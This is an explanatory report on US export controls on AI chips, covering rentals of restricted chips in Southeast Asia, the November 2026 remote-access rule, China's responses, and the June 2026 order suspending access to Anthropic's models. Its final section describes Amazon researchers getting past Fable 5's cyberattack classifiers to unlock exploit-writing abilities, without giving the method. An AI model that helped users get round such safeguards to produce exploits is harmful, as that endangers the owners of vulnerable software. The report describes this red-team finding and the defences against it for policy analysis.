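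Location checks would make reselling chips riskier and expose diversions sooner. They would not reveal who is using a chip that stays where it should be, which matters because customers in China can rent chips abroad. They would do little about the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have probably already delivered.

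## Renting restricted chips in other countries

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own, in a country where it has no staff. It sends its code and data to a data centre over the internet, pays for the computing time, and downloads the trained model. US export rules apply when someone ships a chip or hands it over, but a rented chip stays where it is. For several years, Chinese companies used this gap in the rules to train models on chips they could not legally buy.

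### Why renting seemed to be lawful

Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the October 2023 rule required a licence to export a restricted chip anywhere in the world if it was "to or for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Alibaba therefore could not buy restricted chips for its own building in Malaysia without a licence. But the rule did not require a licence for all exports of these chips to Malaysia or Singapore, so a local operator could buy them freely and rent them to Alibaba. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly treat a chip rented to a Chinese company as a chip "for" that company.

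Chinese companies needed a licence to put restricted chips in their own data centres abroad, but not to rent them in data centres owned by others. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports, from records that the House committee released in November 2026, that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without action. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that there was no cap on how much a Chinese customer could rent, even of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and which Nvidia could not sell to China.

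The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that renting had grown steadily since the US restricted the H20 that April. According to ServerNews' Russian-language account of the report, *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*, Chinese companies lease space in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run. One operator in Singapore called this the obvious choice, saying that the best models need the best chips and that everything was legal. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, partly on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the bans. Chinese law also bars companies from sending personal data abroad, so they had to adapt models for local customers inside the country.

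By May 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to be training their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They could also have rented chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

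If the common reading of the 2023 rule was right, these rentals were avoidance rather than evasion. BIS now says the common reading was wrong. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's claim that a chip was always "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS has told exporters who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions about past deals "significant but contestable". Even if BIS is right, the leases would be a strange kind of evasion, because newspapers were reporting on them while the agency took no action.

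### How much computing power China rents

Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing rented from foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the totals behind these shares, with remote access supplying 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (22 per cent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027 (32 per cent). Renting would therefore account for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China gains in between, or 43 per cent of the growth. The institute was urging Washington to restrict foreign clouds when it published the forecast,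 so the 2027 figure presumably shows what would happen without a new rule.

Nobody outside the data centres has a full list of tenants, so all these figures are uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of it rented, and named remote access and smuggling as the two main sources of uncertainty. In November, using a new estimation model, it put the rented share at roughly a fifth. A change that large in seven months probably reflects the change of model more than a change in how much China rents.

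Rented chips' share of the total also understates how useful they are for training, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. When ChinaTalk counts only the computing power that could train the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites Institute for Progress figures that attribute a further fifth of China's AI computing power to smuggling. If that is roughly right, more than two-fifths of the total came through routes that bypassed the shipping rule.

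### From a cap on countries to a check on customers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each middle-tier country, such as Switzerland or Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could import up to twice as many if it adopted controls like America's. Under that cap, Malaysia could hardly have become a major supplier of computing power to China, although American cloud companies with US government approval could have built data centers there outside the cap.

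Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS could have restricted rentals in the meantime by attaching conditions to export licences, and suggests it held back because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. BIS did use such a condition for H200 sales to China, where its January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

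The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its controls on the parameters of advanced models. BIS issued it without the usual advance notice and will take comments until 19 January 2027. The new rule has no national quotas. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies. Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

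"Knows" has a broad meaning here. The seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, which must show whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew. BIS has also extended the rule to some customers with no Chinese owner. Holland & Knight points out that the rule covers renting to a company that trains models for a Chinese developer.

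The restrictions also apply to chips already in place (National Law Review, 2026). A data centre needs permission to start serving covered companies above the threshold with them, and one that was already doing so must get a licence within 90 days. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters must file monthly reports on those exempt sales. The Commerce Department found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would be diverted (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This part of the rule is about smuggling more than renting.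 But when BIS considers an application, it will look at how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, so host governments have a reason to police their data centres.

### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent 757 of them to covered companies without crossing the threshold. The number is smaller for newer chips. For example, it is 222 for Nvidia's B300, based on figures in National Law Review, which is enough to fill three large 72-chip racks.

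For comparison, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The chips are widely believed to have been A100s, which have a TPP of about 5,000 each. If so, the cluster had about ten times the computing speed that the new rule allows.

| Quantity | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 758 H100s |
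| Licence-free yearly allowance per customer in the AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 H100s |
| Smallest cluster that ChinaTalk counts as useful for frontier training | 2,000 |
| GPT-4's training cluster | 25,000, of an older type |
| AI Diffusion Rule cap for a middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 H100s |
| Lease to Tencent that Oracle cancelled in November 2026 | 100,000 |

The threshold limits how fast rented chips can compute but not how long a tenant can use them, so a patient tenant could still do a fair amount of training. On 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second (12 million ÷ 16). If training uses 40 per cent of that peak, a reasonable assumption for a large run, 90 days would yield about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. A small Chinese company could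 rent enough abroad to train a modest model, adapt an existing one, run research experiments or serve a limited number of users. A company that wanted to serve tens of millions of people from a foreign data centre would need a licence.

If BIS counted every site separately, an operator could stay under the threshold by dividing a large cluster into small ones, such as ten sites with 700 H100s each. BIS therefore adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network and operate as a single pool. If the ten sites were linked, they would count as one site with 7,000 chips. Unconnected sites still count separately, but it is hard to train a large model across them because their chips cannot exchange results quickly.

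Computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees, needs no licence, though somebody has to file a report with BIS. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the H200 licences, warned that a broad reading would make this exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The exemption may matter more than the threshold. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. The same chips can also train language models, and BIS has not explained how it will distinguish between the two uses.

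The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was considering in February 2026, would bring some foreign use of US-based chips under export control law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Until Congress passes a law like this, a Chinese company that loses its lease in Johor may be able to rent chips in the United States, if it accepts that US intelligence agencies can watch it more easily there.

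### Whether a rented chip is safer than one that was sold

The argument for tolerating rentals is that the chips' owner can end them. Oracle cancelled its reported five-year lease to Tencent in early November, before the new rule existed, after US officials expressed concern. US officials can't cut off access to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen this way. Legal rentals also weaken the incentive to smuggle, because a company that can rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less reason to pay a smuggler's premium for them.

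Cutting off a tenant's access to rented chips stops any service running on them and prevents the next training run, but the tenant keeps the models it has already trained. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. The power to cut off a tenant also does little if nobody uses it, and the US government mostly did not use it for three years.

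A rented chip is probably less dangerous than a smuggled one but is nearly as useful for training. Restricting rentals should reduce risk if most of the lost computing power is not replaced, but could increase it if most is replaced by smuggled chips that no foreign operator controls.

ChinaTalk has modelled the first of these effects, measuring delay as how much later China's frontier computing power reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. Each 10 per cent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay China by more than five months. The biggest unknown in the model is how much the rule will stop, which depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many tenants hide behind intermediaries. The delay in capability would probably be shorter. On the Institute for Progress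 figures, the United States has about sixteen times China's computing power for training, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

### First reactions

Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and the company will train more of its models on chips from its own subsidiary. Both companies are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories such as Moonshot and Zhipu have smaller reserves, and they need to release models regularly to raise money.

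A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company's major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of six months, if it lost all overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and is late. One source blamed the new restrictions for a possible delay into 2027. However, Lin also describes American efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of US models, which could slow the same companies.

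The rule also tightens the checks on factories that make chips to Chinese designs. TSMC and Samsung reacted within days by starting to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, the Financial Times reported. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider challenging the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period closes.

Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Neither is among the five countries with the new destination licence, but the limit on serving covered companies still applies in both, so a large lease in either would need a licence from BIS. Leasing without one would be evasion, unlike the Johor leases, which were avoidance.

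## How Chinese developers responded to scarce chips

Smuggling and renting gave Chinese developers more chips than US officials intended, but far fewer than their American competitors had. The Chinese developers made better use of the chips they could get, bought Chinese-made ones, and published models for other people to run. Critics say the chip controls have caused a great deal of what economists call induced innovation, in which the scarcity of an input leads people to invent ways of doing without it. This is hard to test, because Chinese developers had reasons to do all three of these things before the first chip rule of October 2022.

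### More efficient models

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, is the usual example. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) puts R1's training cost at $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, but adds that total development probably cost much more. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 chip (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The H800 was nearly as good as the banned H100, so R1 partly showed how little the 2022 rule had restricted.

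Tencent could power its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, a weaker chip that BIS did not yet restrict. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) concludes from this that efficiency gains had eroded the lead the controls were meant to protect.

Chinese developers have since done much more with little compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index, and estimates the training compute of some of the models it scores.

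| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
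| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4, although DeepSeek trained it with a fifth of the computation. Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored only one point higher, though DeepSeek had five more months to work on its model.

Much of this would probably have happened without the controls. By Abiri's figures, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, before the controls could have mattered. Jin and colleagues cite a 280-fold fall between November 2022 and October 2024 in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, and that trend was worldwide. Developers with plenty of chips also want efficiency, because they can use what they save on one model for the next. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss-120b with about as much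 computation as DeepSeek used for V3.2.

Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese researchers published more, relative to Americans, on compressing models and running them efficiently. However, they compared numbers of papers rather than shares of each country's output, and China's total output of AI papers was also growing quickly, so the increase may partly reflect that growth. Scarcity may well have made Chinese teams look harder for ways to save compute. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use the same methods on all of its chips.

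### Huawei and Chinese-made chips

The case for induced innovation is stronger with Huawei. After the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019, it lost Google's services for its phones and developed its own operating system. It also lost access to newer chips from TSMC and Samsung (Cao, de Nicola et al., *Technological Decoupling?*, 2024). Huawei had little choice but to find substitutes, and its Ascend AI chips now come mainly from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

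The Chinese government made technological self-reliance a national priority in its Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020, before the chip controls, so Chinese chipmakers would have received public money without them. But they also needed customers, and a company that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to accept a worse chip. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, describes rising use of Chinese AI processors and argues that the controls have made the push for autonomy more urgent and more unified.

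The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines. In 2019, SMIC would have acquired an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the finest circuits, if governments had not blocked the sale. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that SMIC would then probably have bought many more and could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Nobody can check this guess, but it suggests that US controls on machinery limit what Huawei can sell to the customers it gains from US controls on finished chips.

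Memory is another constraint. Large AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in 2024, and Huawei can make little use of more processors from SMIC without more memory. Even Nvidia improves memory slowly. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, the calculating speed of its best data-centre chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years, while the size and speed of their memory took about twice as long.

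So far the limits on supply seem to matter more than the extra demand. Huawei's capacity is forecast to fall by more than half relative to Nvidia's between 2025 and 2027, but Huawei could double its output in that time and still fit the forecast if Nvidia's grew nearly fivefold. Even so, now that the United States has restricted renting, Alibaba plans to train more of its models on chips from its own subsidiary, which is the kind of substitution critics predicted.

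### Open-weight models

Publishing a model suits a company with few chips, because whoever downloads it supplies the hardware to run it. But it also suits any company trying to win users from a market leader, and developers outside China were publishing models too. Abiri reports that the share of new foundation models (large, general-purpose models) that were open rose from 44 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2023. The American and Chinese governments both had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls.

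Jin and colleagues looked for an effect of US policy on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted how often developers made their own copies of projects related to language models in the weeks around three rounds of export controls and the CHIPS Act, which subsidised American chip factories. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The Chinese increase was about twelve times the American one, but it amounted to only one extra copy of each project every seven weeks.

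The classification is also rough, because Jin and colleagues inferred each developer's country from the time of day they were active. If they used the UTC timestamps in GitHub's records, they counted activity during most of the European working day as Chinese. Copying also measures demand for open models, whereas the claim about chip controls mostly concerns why companies release them. The evidence that the controls caused the releases is therefore weak.

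If they did cause some, this could be the most dangerous response, because a limit aimed at China would have helped spread capability to many other actors.

### What economists found at restricted firms

Most of the econometric evidence comes from older US rules, because economists need several years of data. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change at restricted firms with the change at similar unrestricted firms:

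effect = (restricted firms after − before) − (comparison firms after − before)

The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups alike, such as growth in the Chinese economy. The method fails if the two groups would have diverged anyway.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 rule on goods with possible military uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. At the restricted firms, imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90 per cent, and purchases from other countries did not make up the loss. Their research spending rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent.

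BIS considered whether a product had military uses and whether other countries sold it when choosing the 18 categories, so the choice was not random. Liu and colleagues found no sign that innovation at the two groups of firms was diverging before 2007, which supports comparing them. But when they matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in patents still was.

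Cao and colleagues found the opposite for the Entity List. They matched listed Chinese firms with unlisted firms in the same sector with similar patenting histories. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent when they gave more weight to frequently cited patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. This may explain part of the conflict with the 2007 study. A firm that can't import a component has a reason to invent a replacement, but if it is on the Entity List, it may also lose the people who helped it invent.

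Other studies of the Entity List disagree about whether it increased innovation. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* uses data from 2017 to 2022 on companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges, and finds that sanctioned companies increased their patents and research spending. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds no increase in research spending at sanctioned firms between 2015 and 2022. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports more innovation among the suppliers and competitors of sanctioned firms, with state-owned companies leading the increase. Private firms had led the response to the 2007 rule. Government orders may matter as much as scarcity where state-owned companies lead the response.

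The evidence that listing hurts a business is clearer. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that it cuts revenue by 58 per cent and employment by 33 per cent, generally without forcing firms to close. They could not see whether firms set up new, unlisted companies to get round the rules, so some of the lost business may only have moved to such companies.

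Even a reliable increase in patents would not show an increase in capability. The firms in the 2007 study patented more while their sales fell by 3.4 per cent, as one would expect if they were spending money to replace things they used to buy. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting technological improvement. They also found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361 per cent more patents on related technology, but this was an increase of 0.07 patents per firm per year, from a base of about 0.02.

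Companies also file patents where they expect to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American applications to China's patent office fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, relative to other fields. This was presumably because American inventors had less to protect in China, not because they had become less inventive. A chipmaking patent may also describe a new process without showing how many working chips a factory can make with it.

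### How far behind the models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

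The size of the lag depends on the test. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on a different index, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched the score of an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model was 9 points ahead of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags from the autumn, of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber skills. These are similar to the Institute for Progress figure for Chinese models in general.

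Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, since developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month gap would really be seven or eight months, close to the autumn figures. However, some private tests may overstate the gap, because the testers run open models through outside companies whose versions can perform worse than the originals.

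The best Chinese models are now good enough for commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay for closed models to do.

### How a small gap in models can coexist with a large gap in chips

Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. For training alone, the Institute for Progress puts the ratio at sixteen. Simple arithmetic helps explain how the lag could still be only a few months.

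Suppose that a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year. A follower has equally good methods and grows at the same rate, but uses only 1/R as much computation. It then reaches each level of capability after a delay of

lag in years = log R ÷ log G

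The computation that large models require doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which is a factor of 2.3 to 4 a year. If methods also become about three times as efficient each year, as the falling cost of GPT-3's level of performance suggests, the product of the two rates, G, is roughly 7 to 12. If G is 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation is one year behind, and one with a sixteenth is about 14 months behind. Most of the apparent paradox arises because the frontier moves so fast that even a huge disadvantage in chips puts a developer little more than a year behind.

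The measured lags are still shorter than that, partly because followers learn from leaders by reading their research and distilling their models, and partly because no country puts all its chips into one model. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 in about twelve days. China probably has the equivalent of a few million H100s, far more than a single training run of this size needs.

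The chip shortage limits how many experiments developers can run before training a model and how many people can use the model afterward. A benchmark score measures how good a model's answers are, not how many its developer can produce. China could therefore be six months behind in its best model and much further behind in the amount of work its models do.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

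Nvidia argues that refusing to sell to China builds a rival industry there, while selling keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. René Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, has made the same case, saying that export controls force "other ecosystems to grow up". Developers who use CUDA, Nvidia's software, would have to rewrite some of their programs to run on Huawei's chips, and few will bother while they can buy from Nvidia. Sales to China would also pay for Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's.

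Most of the semiconductor sales that American companies would lose in a complete break with China might go to firms outside mainland China. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates these losses at about $77 billion in the first year. In its model, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain a combined $62 billion. Chinese firms might take a larger share later, since new chip factories take years to build. But if America's allies joined the controls, their firms could not take those sales, and Chinese chipmakers would face less foreign competition at home.

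The evidence doesn't show that controls have reduced American research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Those affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68 per cent more on research in the two years after them than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 per cent more. The difference is probably because the affected companies tended to sell the chips that the AI boom made profitable. The study had no patent data for this period, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months.

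Abiri, arguing about how China adapted, cites this study as a sign that controls strengthened the companies they affected. But the study covers the companies that sold the chips, not the Chinese companies that could no longer buy them. It is therefore evidence about whether controls damage American industry, not evidence that they helped Chinese industry.

Supporters of controls reply that Beijing had already decided to replace American chips. China's restrictions on importing the H20 support this view, since American sales can't keep China dependent if its government refuses to accept that. Nvidia's side could answer that Beijing refused because Washington had shown it would cut off supply. The dependence argument also has an internal problem, because dependence gives the United States power over China only if Washington is willing to stop selling at some point.

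Both sides may be right over different periods, since a limit could hold back Chinese AI for several years and also make a strong Chinese chip industry more likely in the 2030s. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that the restrictions have limited China's access to equipment for the next generation of chips, but that Chinese investment has risen and American firms have lost market share.

Seeing what Chinese companies buy when both governments let them choose would help distinguish the two readings. If they chose Nvidia chips and cancelled orders with Huawei, that would support Nvidia's argument. The H200 licences could have provided this test, but very few chips arrived. Sales in other countries would also help, since customers who are free to buy from Nvidia will choose Huawei only if its chips are competitive.

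Economists could also compare products under US export controls with similar products that aren't. If Chinese firms replaced foreign suppliers equally fast in both groups, Chinese state policy would be a more likely cause than the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gathers some of the evidence needed to make this comparison for chipmaking equipment, drawing on Chinese policy documents and companies' market shares.

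The claim that scarcity still holds China back is easier to test. The rental rule of November 2026 should soon reduce Chinese developers' computing power. If scarcity matters as much as supporters of controls believe, major Chinese models should come out less often during 2027 and fall further behind, and Chinese companies should have to ration access to them.

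## Restricted access to frontier models

A developer needs chips to train a model, but people almost anywhere can use a trained model over the internet. To keep foreigners from using an American model, the US government has to restrict access to the model itself. It first did this on 12 June 2026, with an order that covered Anthropic's two newest models and lasted 18 days.

### The order and its trigger

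Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

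According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department required the company to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

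The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Accounts differ on how serious the problem was. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, cites public reports that the method unlocked unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic says the flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known.

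Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the order withheld nothing that a foreign user couldn't get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials had to act before they had any such comparison. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. It was therefore reasonable to worry that a worse bypass would follow the first reported one.

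### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mondaq identifies the legal grounds as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign person in the world, a reach Mondaq calls unprecedented.

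The order also treated access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or the underlying technology. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Commerce required a licence before someone in Canada could use Fable 5, while Chinese companies were training models on rented chips in Malaysia without one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

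Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It also argues that nobody can yet make a model that resists every bypass, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop almost all new releases if the same standard applied to every company.

### How access came back

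In another letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

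Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

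Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. One criterion is how far a bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do. A limit on access should be judged by the same comparison, because it withholds only what the restricted model can do beyond the best alternative. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

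### Staged release

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an order. On 26 June it began releasing its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to cooperate on such releases.

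In a staged release, vetted organisations get the model first, or get a version with fewer safeguards, and the public gets it later. This is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Staged release creates the same kind of gap in access as a capability limit, though it isn't strictly one because no law compels the developer. It is also easier to maintain than a recall, because a developer that starts with a list of approved users doesn't have to take anything away from existing customers or work out the nationality of millions of people.

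### What excluded users and governments did

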